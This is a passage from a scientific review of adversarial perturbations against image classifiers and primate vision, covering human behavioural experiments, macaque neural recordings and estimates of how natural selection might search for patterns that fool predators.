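Neuroscientists have already run this kind of search on parts of a living visual system. In 2019, Ponce and colleagues evolved images for neurons in monkeys using DeePSim, an image generator that makes texture-like pictures. Wang and Ponce extended the method in 2026, in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, by running DeePSim and BigGAN side by side while recording from V1, V4 and posterior IT in macaques. In each session, they scored each picture by the firing rate at one recording site, usually a small cluster of neurons. CMA-ES, an optimisation algorithm, then used the scores to propose the next batch.

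Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by a 150-millisecond gap. Sessions ran for 10 to 60 batches of 25 to 40 pictures, or 250 to 2,400 pictures in total. DeePSim takes 4,096 numbers as input, though about 500 dimensions capture most of the variation in its pictures. This version of BigGAN takes 256 numbers. Firing rates rose significantly in 74% of DeePSim searches and 55% of BigGAN searches. In IT, successful DeePSim searches took about 22 batches, or roughly 550 to 880 pictures, to make most of their gains.

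The choice of search space mattered here too. At the V1 sites, all ten searches with the texture generator succeeded and all ten with the object generator failed. In IT, the two generators did about equally well. In John (2026), *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”*, Wang compares a poor match to a patron and an artist who speak different languages.

A noisy biological response can therefore guide a search through hundreds of dimensions in a few minutes of viewing. But the search had a graded score to follow, the firing rate at one small site, and the goal was to raise that rate, not to make the monkey mistake one object for another. A predator's decision depends on many neurons, and an opponent in the wild can't measure the activity of any of them.

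### One pattern, many viewing conditions

The attacks on networks described above feed exact pixel values to one fixed classifier, but a pattern on an animal's body has to work on many viewers, from different distances and angles, and in different light. *Synthesizing robust adversarial examples* (Athalye and colleagues, 2017) is an early study of perturbations that survive such changes. Alzantot and colleagues cite it as evidence that adversarial examples can work in the physical world.

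A simple calculation shows why a perturbation that has to work in many viewing conditions should be more visible. Suppose there are K conditions, the decision boundary lies at distance ρ in each, and the directions towards it are all perpendicular to one another. A perturbation that works in every condition needs a component of ρ in each direction, so its length is ρ√K. For 100 conditions, it would be ten times as long as for one. If the direction were the same in every condition, the length would not grow at all. Real viewing conditions presumably lie between these two cases.

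Alzantot and colleagues had a similar problem attacking a defence that randomly discards half the pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest, so the same image gets a different score each time. They averaged the scores from 32 queries for every candidate and counted a success only if the network gave the target label three times in a row. On small photographs, the attack succeeded only 70% of the time, with a median of about 188,000 queries, even though they allowed three times the usual change per pixel value. Without the defence, it succeeded 96.5% of the time, with a median of 804 queries.

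Differences between viewers have a similar effect. When Lapid and colleagues tried perturbations evolved on the network VGG-16 on another, Inception-v3, 12.5% worked at a limit of 6/255 and 59% at 24/255. Two networks trained on the same photographs may well be more alike than two species of predator. If so, a perturbation in nature would have to be more visible to fool both predators.

### What a species could afford

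The searches differ in their feedback and their goals, so the figures below are only a guide to the scale of the task.

| Search | Feedback | Images tested |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO, chosen wrong label (Alzantot and colleagues) | Scores | 2.6 million (median of successes) |
| GenAttack, chosen wrong label (Alzantot and colleagues) | Scores | 11,081 (median) |
| Any wrong label, 6/255, ResNet50 (Lapid and colleagues) | Scores | 211 (median) |
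| Boundary Attack (Brendel and colleagues) | Label only | About 800,000 (from the 72-fold ratio) |
| GuidedRay, chosen wrong label (Yuan and colleagues) | Label only, plus an example of the target | Limits of 500 to 5,000 |
| Disagreement between two networks (Reznik and colleagues) | Scores | At most 11,000 per run |
| Higher firing rate in a monkey (Wang and Ponce) | Firing rate | 250 to 2,400 |

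A hypothetical moth population with 100,000 adults per generation and one generation a year would produce a billion adults in 10,000 years. That is far more than the number of queries in any of these searches, and 10,000 generations is more than GenAttack needed.

But each moth provides much less information than a query with scores. Whether it survives or dies gives at most one bit, and about half a bit on average if only 10% die. Many deaths also have nothing to do with the wing pattern. Averaging over many moths gives a graded score, because moths with a slightly better pattern survive slightly more often. If moths with one pattern survive 50% of the time and moths with another survive 51%, it takes about 20,000 of each for the difference to be twice its standard error. The billion moths would then allow about 25,000 such comparisons. If the difference were ten percentage points, 200 moths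 of each would be enough, allowing about 2.5 million comparisons.

On these figures, a search through a few hundred dimensions looks feasible, but a label-only search through every pixel looks doubtful unless single changes greatly affect survival. The query counts were measured, but the conversion from queries to deaths is an estimate. The population size and time span are invented, and selection acts on many variants at once, which sexual reproduction recombines, rather than comparing patterns two at a time. The calculation also assumes that predators stay the same for 10,000 years, though they can learn and evolve. Any of these could change the result by a large factor.

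The number of dimensions in an animal's pattern is also a guess. It is surely far below 150,528, since genes control patches, stripes and spots rather than each point of the skin. Having fewer dimensions shortens the search but lengthens the perturbation needed. By the √(d/m) rule, an opponent with 150 random directions needs a perturbation about 32 times as long as the worst case. If the nearest boundary were at distance 1, the perturbation would have a length of about 32, which people can easily see. It could be much shorter if the pattern happened to match a weakness of the viewer, as stripes do for convolutional networks.

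Natural selection also doesn't require changes to be small. A moth gains nothing from staying close to its ancestors' pattern unless a larger change harms it in some other way. Large changes are also much easier to find. Against the ResNet50, Lapid and colleagues needed a median of 211 queries when changes were limited to 6/255, and one query when the limit was 18/255. If opponents in nature find patterns that exploit a viewer's weaknesses, most of these patterns will probably be plainly visible, so viewers would have faced little selection for defences against changes too small to notice.

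## Experiments on human observers

People may have no defence against changes too small to notice if such changes have been rare in nature. Experimenters can test this only by showing people perturbations designed using a guide model. A fall in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because almost any pattern laid over a photograph makes the object harder to see. To show that people are vulnerable, the perturbation must reduce accuracy more than a pattern of the same size and texture does or, better still, make people more likely to choose the particular wrong answer it was designed to produce.

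### Brief glimpses

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* reports an experiment with 38 people. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns to cut short the brain's processing of the picture. The viewer then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. People make mistakes at this speed even on unaltered photographs, so a small extra effect is easier to measure.

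Elsayed and colleagues optimised each perturbation against ten networks at once, because one that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They also added a layer to the front of each network that blurred the picture towards its edges, roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, which limits the perturbation's length to 48.7 for a 224 by 224 picture. Changes of this size are visible, but people with unlimited time generally still recognised the original object.

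As a control, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size and texture but meant it no longer lined up with the picture. Flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while upright ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more errors with the upright version. Veerabadran and colleagues later estimated this difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). With images of cats and dogs, only 22 of 35 people were less accurate with upright perturbations than with flipped ones.

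The upright perturbation might only have covered up the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. To check this, Elsayed and colleagues showed people pictures of other things, such as aeroplanes, perturbed by up to 40/255 towards either "cat" or "dog", and made them choose between the two animals. People chose the targeted animal more than half the time, and the other two pairs of categories gave the same result. Covering up parts of an aeroplane would not make it look more like a dog than a cat, so the perturbations must have carried some information about the target that people could use.

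Elsayed and colleagues suggested that people with more time recover by using the brain's feedback connections, which the guide models lacked. They also allowed that people with unlimited time might be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that can't be found using a network without feedback. A later experiment gives little reason to think that a longer look removes the effect. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with no time limit, and about 50 people made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of the controls. That gap of 4.6 points is within the range for brief glimpses. The comparison is loose because the participants and setting were different, and the researchers suspect that covered-up detail explains part of the effect.

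### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can tell how a network would label an image. They mostly used fooling images, patterns that look like nothing recognizable but that a network labels as some object with high confidence. They ran eight experiments with about 160 to 370 people each, and participants usually had to guess which label a machine had given. The first experiment used 48 patterns that an evolutionary algorithm had produced to fool AlexNet. Participants chose between AlexNet's label and a random alternative, and they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time.

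Zhou and Firestone stressed how many participants beat chance, which was 98% in the first experiment and about 90% when people chose from 48 labels. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that a person can beat chance and still disagree with the network nearly all the time. With 48 images and 48 labels, two matches were enough to count. By their calculation, the same method would find that about 45% of blindfolded participants agreed with the network. They worked out the average agreement instead:

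| Images | Labels or pictures to choose from | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns, random alternative | 2 | 74% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, network's second choice as alternative | 2 | 62% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, guess the machine's label | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Evolved patterns, "What is this?" | 48 | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 29% | 12.5% |
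| Handwritten digits with altered pixels | 9 | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 73% | 50% |
| Computer-drawn objects with an adversarial texture | 2 | 60% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues then showed how much people's agreement with the network depends on the alternative labels they are offered. One of the evolved patterns contains a bright orange curve, and the network labels it a volcano. People can rule out most random alternatives by colour and shape alone, so the researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also fit an orange curve. Across ten patterns with four labels each, agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with competing ones, where guessing would give 25%. In another experiment, they used gradient search against two networks to make images that look like static. People matched these to the networks' labels no better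 than chance, either overall or for any single image.

The competing labels also bias the result, but in the other direction. The researchers chose these labels by eye for the visible features they shared with the pattern, so people who judged by those features would inevitably agree less with the network. Neither 49.8% nor 28.5% is the true level of agreement. The experiments do show that people used plainly visible colours and shapes, which often fitted several labels.

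Zhou and Firestone note that people can match a label to an odd pattern without being fooled by it. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, but a classifier has to pick one of its labels and cannot express the difference. Their experiments are therefore better evidence of how similar people and networks are than of whether people are vulnerable.

They also doubted that people could see anything of the wrong category in the panda type of perturbation, which changes every pixel by a tiny amount. They suggested that the reason may be the eye's limited sensitivity to detail and contrast, rather than the way people recognise objects. This robustness would then be a by-product of how the eye is built. Dujmović and colleagues don't think limited acuity can be the main explanation, because many attacks use features that people see clearly but ignore.

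### Choosing between nearly identical pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues tested much smaller changes and let people look for as long as they wanted. Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side and chose which was more like, for example, a cat. The photograph's obvious content was the same in both, so it could not help them choose. The perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels. The images were 256 by 256 pixels, so the maximum perturbation length was 3.5 at the smallest limit and 28 at the largest.

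They ran three experiments of this kind, because each had a weakness that another could cover:

- In one, 389 people compared a picture made more typical of its own category with one made less typical. The question is natural, but sharpening or blurring might be enough to explain the answers.
- In another, 396 people compared a picture perturbed towards a new category with the same picture carrying that perturbation flipped left to right. The two perturbations had the same size and texture, though the unflipped one distorted the picture more visibly. A further check indicated that people weren't choosing by distortion.
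- In the third, 389 people compared pictures perturbed towards two different new categories, such as cat and truck. The researchers asked about each category in turn, so a general preference for one picture could not explain answers that changed with the question.

In all three experiments, people were slightly more likely than chance to choose the picture that the guide models favoured. The excess over 50% was 3 to 5 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two (95% confidence intervals, over all sizes of change). It grew with the size of the change but was already reliable at 2 grey levels. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) add that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily (*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*).

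The effect is far weaker in people than in networks. In the third experiment, with perturbations of 2 grey levels, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network that was not used to design the perturbations made it 85.3% of the time. We can compare these rates if we assume that each choice depends on a signal from the perturbation plus normally distributed noise. A choice rate p then corresponds to a signal of Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations of the noise, which is 0.05 for people and 1.05 for the network. In this simple model, the signal was about 20 times weaker in people relative to the noise. Some of that noise is inattention, so this ratio probably exaggerates the difference in vision.

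People also made few errors when asked to identify a single perturbed picture, even with perturbations of 16 grey levels. Information from the perturbation evidently reaches the brain and can sway a choice between two otherwise equal options, but it rarely makes people misidentify the object in the photograph. Limited acuity therefore can't be the only reason people resist these perturbations.

It is less clear why perturbations bias people and networks in the same direction. Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a self-attention network, which combines information from distant parts of a picture and resembles the visual cortex less. Perturbations from both networks biased people in the predicted direction, to about the same small extent. When people had to choose between a picture from each, they preferred the one from the self-attention network, whose perturbations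 followed the edges in the photograph more closely. The researchers infer that people and networks respond to the same subtle statistical regularities of natural images, and that similar architecture contributes little to the shared bias. If they are right, some of this sensitivity comes with learning to see natural scenes well, and a defence that removed it might make ordinary vision worse.

### Perturbations that change what people report

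The earlier guide models were all either standard networks or chosen for accuracy, and their perturbations barely changed what people said they saw. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations made with a different kind of guide model changed people's answers much more. They recruited 119 people online and showed them pictures at the centre of gaze for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards. Participants then chose one of nine categories (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect) with no time limit. Some trials showed only a circle or a triangle, so that the researchers could estimate how often each person pressed a button at random and correct for it.

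The guide models were the four versions of ResNet50 described earlier, one standard and three robustly trained with perturbations of length up to 1, 3 or 10. The researchers used each model to make two kinds of perturbation. One pushed the model away from the correct category and towards any other, and the other pushed it towards a category chosen in advance.

With a pixel budget of 30, perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect on people, while those from the network trained at length 3 changed about 90% of reports. In the chosen-category test, people reported the category that the researchers had picked in advance about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. This result rules out the possibility that the perturbations generally just made the animals unrecognisable. The 90% figure alone could not rule that out, because someone guessing among nine categories would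 miss the original one 89% of the time.

The result did not depend on the particular photographs. People reported the chosen category 51% of the time when the starting pictures showed the same nine categories but came from elsewhere, and 55% of the time when they were miscellaneous pictures from the internet and social media. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the result was not due to the brief 200-millisecond exposure.

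Gaziv and colleagues tested people alongside a surrogate, a second robustly trained network. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to reduce people's accuracy by as much as the surrogate's. Even this difference probably overstates people's relative robustness, because the guide model resembled the surrogate much more closely than it did a human brain.

Compared with a standard network, people still look very robust. The Boundary Attack fooled a standard ResNet50 with perturbations of median length about 0.12, while Gaziv and colleagues obtained their headline figures for people with a budget of 30, about 250 times as large. The tasks differ, because it is easier to push a network into any of 999 wrong categories, many of them closely related to the right one, than to make a person classify a dog as a crab. Gaziv and colleagues also used an imperfect guide. With a better guide,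 a much smaller budget might be enough, so the ratio is an upper limit on the human advantage.

The robustly trained network is a better guide to human perception than a standard one, but this doesn't mean that people became robust through adversarial training, and Gaziv and colleagues explicitly don't claim that they did. Training on larger perturbations is also not always better. At a given budget, perturbations made with the network trained at length 10 disrupted people's answers less than those made with the network trained at length 3.

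### A new object in the picture

One serious objection is that a budget of 30 may be enough to put a new animal into the picture, in which case people correctly reported what was there. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of length 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using a change of length 22. Random noise of the same length left the original objects easy to recognise.

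They state the problem in general terms. Let O(x) be the right answer for image x. Then define

ε*(x) = the length of the smallest change that makes some other answer right

An observer makes a mistake by switching to another category when a change is shorter than ε*(x), and may make one by keeping the same answer when the change is longer. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the second kind of error with handwritten digits. They altered 100 digits by up to 0.4 per pixel value, and people gave 88% of the hand-altered digits a new label. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of ordinary test digits under changes of this size. It agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-altered digits, because its robustness made it ignore changes that altered which digit people saw.

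In a control that bears on the objection, Gaziv and colleagues blended each starting picture with a random photograph from the target category, stopping at the same budget. People chose the target category no more often than at baseline at any budget up to 30, so moving a picture this far towards a real photograph of a cat is not enough to make people see a cat.

But this control is a weak answer to Tramèr and colleagues. The typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is about 130, so a blend of length 30 contains the second photograph at a strength of only 30/130, or 23%, and much of the change goes into the background. Retouching can concentrate the change on the object. If photographs differ by about the same amount everywhere, replacing a fraction s of one with the matching part of another takes a length of about 130√s. A length of 30 is therefore enough to replace 5.3% of the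 picture completely, which is a square about 52 pixels wide in a 224 by 224 image. A small animal would fit in that square, as would a new head for a larger one, and the same length can replace a larger area where the colours already match.

Gaziv and colleagues also started from pure random noise, and people then reported the chosen category 70% of the time, more often than when the starting images were photographs. The researchers note that the pictures made from noise were often unconvincing for some categories, and people had to choose one of the nine animals whatever they saw. Even so, the result suggests that a perturbation of length 30 made with the guide model can depict an animal well enough for people to name it without any help from a photograph.

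A stronger control would ask skilled retouchers to turn a dog into a crab within the same perturbation budget. If they needed no more than the guide model did, there would be little reason to speak of a special weakness in human vision. If the guide model needed much less than any retoucher, it would have found such a weakness. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that people's reports can change under perturbations that researchers had presumed too small to change them, but not how many of the changed reports were mistakes.

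### When a person has made a mistake

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained robust classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. Their best network classified 74% of the pictures correctly when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. From the way accuracy rose with computing power, they predicted that it would level off at about 90%. From a small test on people, they estimated that human accuracy on the attacked pictures is also about 90%.

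Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the missing 10% to invalid images, which the attack has changed so much that the original label no longer fits. One image began as a horse, but people no longer called it one. Yet the caption to some similar images in the same paper presents them as evidence of "brittleness in human visual perception". These descriptions conflict, because if the original label no longer fits, people are right to give a different one, and the 10% is not evidence of brittleness.

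The changes were also strikingly small. Participants in Veerabadran and colleagues' study made few errors in naming a picture at twice the change per pixel value. The two studies used different pictures and different guide models, since Bartoldson and colleagues attacked a robustly trained network. A CIFAR-10 photograph has only 3,072 values, and a small change may be enough to turn a blurry horse into a plausible deer.

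Whether people err in these experiments depends on which of several standards of correctness researchers use. Elsayed and colleagues used the label of the original photograph, and supported this choice by noting that the same pictures generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. This comparison is a reasonable test for mistakes made in haste, but it would miss any mistake that persists with longer viewing. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, longer viewing hardly helped, which could mean either that the illusion persisted or that the perturbation had really put the new animal in the picture.

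A majority vote among viewers similarly cannot reveal a weakness they all share, because they would all give the same wrong answer and it would be counted as correct. Elsayed and colleagues recognised this problem when they wrote that research on people without a time limit will need a better standard than people's own labels. They also pointed out that a perturbed photograph is probably no longer a photograph of any real scene, so there may be no fact about what it shows beyond how it looks to us.

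Natural selection depends on what an object is, not on whether its picture deserves a new label. If a bird mistakes a patch on an edible moth's wing for an owl's eye and flies off, it has lost a meal, even if the patch is such a good likeness that every bird and human would see an eye. By this standard, painting in a new object can cause a real mistake. The objection about large budgets therefore weighs heavily against using Gaziv and colleagues' result to show that people share the networks' odd weaknesses, but it has much less force if the question is what natural selection might have had to defend against.

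Experimenters could study some of this in the laboratory by optimising the surface of a real object and asking people what it is. The correct answer would then depend on the object itself rather than on anyone's impression of a picture.

### Images that divide robust networks

Robustly trained networks are the best predictors of human mistakes so far. Reznik and colleagues tested how closely such networks' judgements match people's, using their 1,008 generated images, each built to make two robust classifiers disagree. Sixty people each saw 168 of the images with no time limit, chose between the two categories and said how sure they were. Ten people judged each image.

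The four classifiers agreed with people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other nine viewers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not just ambiguous. Agreement with the classifiers stayed near 50% even when all ten people gave the same answer, and when people said they were certain.

The design guaranteed an average agreement of about 50% because the two classifiers being compared always disagreed, so each human choice matched exactly one of them. One classifier could still have matched human choices more often than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated a case in which one of the four classified images as people do, its agreement reached 85.5% to 87.9%. None stood out in the real data, so all four must place the boundaries between categories where people don't.

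These images were not small changes to a photograph, and the classifiers had only been trained to give stable answers for images close to ordinary photographs, so the finding does not contradict Gaziv and colleagues. A network can be similar enough to human vision to help produce images that change people's answers, yet still classify many other images differently from people. But the finding does mean that the best available guide models differ considerably from human vision, and a search that relies on them will probably miss some of the images that people misclassify.

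Reznik and colleagues also tested each classifier on images designed to make two of the others disagree. Agreement with people was then much higher, between 64.6% and 72.0%. For 17 further robust networks not used to make the images, it averaged 67.3%, compared with 81.3% between two people. A network's worst disagreements with people appeared only when the search targeted that network.

Nobody has optimised images against a person in this way. In every experiment described here, people judged images optimised against something else, and the networks looked most human when they were tested under the same condition. The researchers cite the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that biological visual systems may have weaknesses specific to each individual, which remain hidden because it is so hard to run the search on one observer. If so, a perturbation that badly fools one person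 might have no effect on another, and averaging over many participants would hide it.

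## Recordings from monkey and human brains

Researchers have come closer to attacking a living visual system by recording from neurons than by collecting people's answers. They can fit a guide model to recordings from a monkey's visual cortex, optimise a perturbation against the model, and then check whether the real neurons respond as predicted.

### Making human faces read as monkey faces

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) used electrodes to record from two macaques' face patches, small regions of IT whose neurons respond much more strongly to faces than to other objects. They trained classifiers to tell human from monkey faces using only the neurons' responses. The classifiers were right about 98% of the time on unaltered faces. The researchers then altered pictures of human faces, and counted an alteration as successful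 if the classifiers labelled the face as a monkey's based on the neurons' responses.

They altered the faces by blending each one with the most similar of 250 monkey faces, or with the output of CycleGAN, a network that translates one kind of picture into another. They also ran two gradient searches, one against 14 artificial networks at once and one against a guide model fitted to the responses of 22 face-patch neurons. The pictures were greyscale, and the average change ranged from 14 to 28 grey levels per pixel. The same change in a colour picture of that size would have a length (L2 norm) of about 21 to 43.

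At the largest change, the CycleGAN blends succeeded 21% of the time, and the best images from the neuron-fitted model succeeded 19% of the time. Images built against artificial networks alone had no effect on the neurons' classification. Even the 21% is weak evidence of a targeted effect, because the CycleGAN changes succeeded 16% of the time when the researchers turned them upside down before adding them, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

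The monkeys only had to look at a spot on the screen, so the experiment did not test what they thought they saw. Yuan and colleagues put that question to people instead. Participants saw each picture for a second or more and then sorted it into one of two categories. The researchers also tried two other changes of category:

| Change attempted | Best success, monkey neurons | Best success, people | Length needed to fool people half the time |
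|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 21% | 64% | 42 |
| Monkey face to human face | 69%, but untargeted changes also succeeded often | 77% | 36 |
| Random noise to human face | 91% | 94% | 13 (extrapolated) |

(The lengths are again those of the same changes in a colour picture.)

For human faces, the images that worked best on people were made with the model fitted to monkey neurons. Blending in the nearest monkey face, with a change of the same size, worked significantly less well, so the model's changes were more efficient than mixing in a real monkey face. Images built against artificial networks alone were generally ineffective on people too.

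Yuan and colleagues report that the networks' threshold was more than 100 times lower than that of primates. They measured size as the mean squared change, which gives a larger ratio than the lengths used so far. For human faces, the threshold was a length of about 2.2 for the networks and about 42 for people, a factor of 19. The researchers add that their reported ratio is probably too high, because they could optimise much better against networks than against primates.

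The result also depended on the category. When the starting picture was noise, people were much easier to fool than networks. But the people had only two options and were told to look for faces, whereas a network had to score "human face" above 1,000 other labels.

### Measuring how far a neuron can be pushed

Yuan and colleagues fitted their guide model once, to unaltered pictures, and its predictions had a correlation of only 0.4 with the neurons' actual responses. Guo and colleagues used a better guide model, refitted it every day, and chose an easier target, the response of a single recording site.

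Let rᵢ(x) be the response of site i to image x. The site's sensitivity at that image is the largest change in response that any perturbation δ within the pixel budget ε can cause:

sᵢ(x, ε) = max |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ)|, over all δ no longer than ε

Guo and colleagues averaged this over many images and divided the result by σᵢ, the standard deviation of the site's responses to different unaltered photographs:

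s̃ᵢ(ε) = sᵢ(ε)/σᵢ

A value of 1 means that the perturbation shifts the response about as far as responses typically vary between photographs. Dividing by σᵢ makes it possible to compare a neuron, whose response is in spikes per second, with a unit in an artificial network, whose response is on an arbitrary scale. It also makes a unit that stays silent for most photographs look more sensitive, because its σᵢ is small.

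For a network unit, the researchers could search for the maximum directly. For a site in the brain, they ran a loop over six days with one macaque:

1. They started from a ResNet50 trained adversarially at length 2, and connected one of its layers to 21 outputs, one for each site. The connections were random at first.
2. They used gradient search on this model to find perturbations that should raise or lower each output, and kept whichever promised the larger change.
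3. They showed the monkey the original and perturbed pictures in random order, each for 100 milliseconds, and counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared.
4. They retrained the whole model on the new recordings, and attacked a fresh set of photographs the next day.

A picture and its perturbed version appeared about 25 minutes apart on average, so the neurons are unlikely to have responded differently just because they had adapted to the picture.

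Neurons respond slightly differently each time the same picture is shown. This noise could make them look sensitive to a perturbation that had no effect, because the average absolute difference between two responses would still be above zero. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by using the previous day's model to predict whether each response would rise or fall. They counted a change in the predicted direction as positive and one in the opposite direction as negative, so pure noise would average out to zero. Wrong predictions lower the estimate, so this method is more likely to understate the sensitivity than to exaggerate it.

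### As sensitive as a robust network

The monkey's 21 sites were about ten times less sensitive than units near the output of a standard ResNet50, which fits the usual view that primate vision is far more robust than a standard network. But units in two robustly trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's sites.

This finding is stronger because the researchers attacked each network unit with full knowledge of the network and kept the best of 100 runs, whereas their figure for the sensitivity of the monkey's sites is only a lower bound. Random noise and blends with other photographs changed the neurons' responses much less than the optimised perturbations did, which may explain why earlier researchers underestimated how sensitive these neurons are.

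Guo and colleagues also looked at category preference, the tendency of a site in IT to respond strongly to some kinds of object and weakly to others. They perturbed pictures from each site's least preferred category to raise the site's response. On average over 17 sites, a perturbation of length 4.0 (standard deviation 1.6) raised the response to the level that the site's preferred pictures evoke. For their example site, whose non-preferred category was dogs, 2.5 was enough. In their discussion, they give 2.5 for the recorded sites in general, which doesn't match the average of 4.0.

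The sites fired an average of 310 spikes per second in response to pictures with perturbations of length 10, compared with 216 for their most preferred categories, but these pictures mostly did not look like the preferred category. A site that responds strongly to one kind of object is therefore not a reliable detector of it, at least for optimised images.

The claim that neurons respond to changes people can't see is based on the detection test described earlier, in which people scored 51%, close to chance. That score is for perturbations of length 1, while reversing a site's preference typically took about four times that length. The claim also compares different species, since the neurons were a monkey's and the people saw perturbations designed for those neurons.

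### Why the guide model matters

The guide model may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since Yuan and colleagues used a standard network and Guo and colleagues used a robustly trained one. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two types directly, fitting a standard ResNet50 and a robustly trained one to the same responses, recorded from face patches in two macaques. The two models predicted the neurons' responses to new photographs about equally well.

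The researchers then used each model to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, from versions that should suppress a site's response to versions that should enhance it. If the model is right, the real responses should rise with each step. In the first monkey, the correlation between intended and actual responses averaged 0.855 for the robustly trained model and 0.470 for the standard one. In the second monkey, the averages were 0.711 and 0.308. Each average covers only five sites, chosen for their reliable responses. When the researchers made images on which the two models' predictions conflicted, only the robustly trained model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings.

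Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger experiment with ten networks and five macaques, including recordings from V4 and an earlier area, V3. Robustly trained networks again gave the most consistent control, both among convolutional networks and among vision transformers. Images made with these networks altered shapes more, while images made with the other networks altered textures. Reznik and colleagues (2026) cite a fuller study by Prince's group as evidence of the same advantage.

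A model can predict a neuron's responses well and still fail to control it. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a linear model. The model predicts the neuron's response to an image with features x as w · x, where w is a list of fitted weights. Natural images vary little in fine detail, so errors in the weights for fine detail hardly affect the predictions. But to control the neuron, the experimenter changes the image in the direction of w, which includes those errors.

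Suppose that the neuron's true weights have length 1 and lie in directions where natural images have variance 1, and that the fitted model adds an error of length 3 in directions where the variance is only 0.01. The error adds 3² × 0.01 = 0.09 to the variance the model fails to explain, so the model still explains 91% of the variance in the neuron's response to natural images. But the model's weights, w, now have length √(1 + 9), or about 3.2, and most of that is error. Shifting an image along w therefore changes the real neuron's response only 1/√10, or about 32%, as much as an ideal perturbation of the same size would. The model predicts ten times the actual change.

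Wang and colleagues report that models that fail at control tend to add fine, high-frequency patterns, as this theory predicts. The theory also suggests why perturbations built on standard networks hardly affect primates. Most of each perturbation may be detail to which the neurons respond little. Neurons tuned to the structure of natural scenes would resist such perturbations as a by-product of that tuning, but they would not be protected against perturbations built on a model that matches them better.

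Models that predict human brain activity are also sensitive to adversarial perturbations. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, fitted 14 networks to brain scans of four people who had viewed 1,000 photographs. Perturbations of length 5, which pilot tests suggested people do not notice, greatly changed the models' predicted responses. Perturbations built on one standard model often had little effect on another. Robustly trained models were more stable. Nobody scanned the four people again with the perturbed photographs, so their brains may not share the models' instability.

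Robust training doesn't improve every measure of similarity to the brain. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* compared many networks and found that adversarial robustness was the only measure that predicted how well a network accounted for neural responses to naturalistic images. But McNeal, Deb and Murty (2025) found in *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* that robust training made models less accurate at predicting brain data. They made models more robust without losing accuracy by limiting each model to fewer of the network's features.

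### Moving several sites at once

Recognition depends on many neurons together, so perturbations that control a whole group of sites are closer to what an attack on perception would need. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tested such perturbations in three macaques, usually on about ten sites in IT at a time. They treated the responses of n sites as a point in n-dimensional space, chose a direction û in that space, and looked for a perturbation that would move the point in that direction and no other. The change in the responses is

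Δ = r(x + δ) − r(x)

The intended effect is the component of Δ along û. The rest is the side effect, which the researchers divided by √(n − 1) so that the number of sites would not affect the comparison. They measured both in standard deviations of the sites' responses to natural images, after removing correlations between sites. On this scale, about four standard deviations cover a site's normal range.

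On the first day they recorded responses to at least 10,000 photographs and fitted a robustly trained ResNet50 to those responses. On the second day they tested perturbations of new photographs. The average shift along the chosen direction was 2.7 standard deviations, about 2.6 times the side effect for a single image. When they targeted a single site, its response shifted by 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations in the three examples shown, while neighbouring sites hardly changed.

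The average of 2.7 probably overstates the method's effect somewhat. In three of the four experiments behind it, the researchers picked the eight directions that their model predicted would be easiest to move along, and the two hardest. The measured shifts were also smaller than the model predicted. The researchers set no limit on how much the pixels could change, and they describe the changes as nearly imperceptible based on inspection, without a behavioural test.

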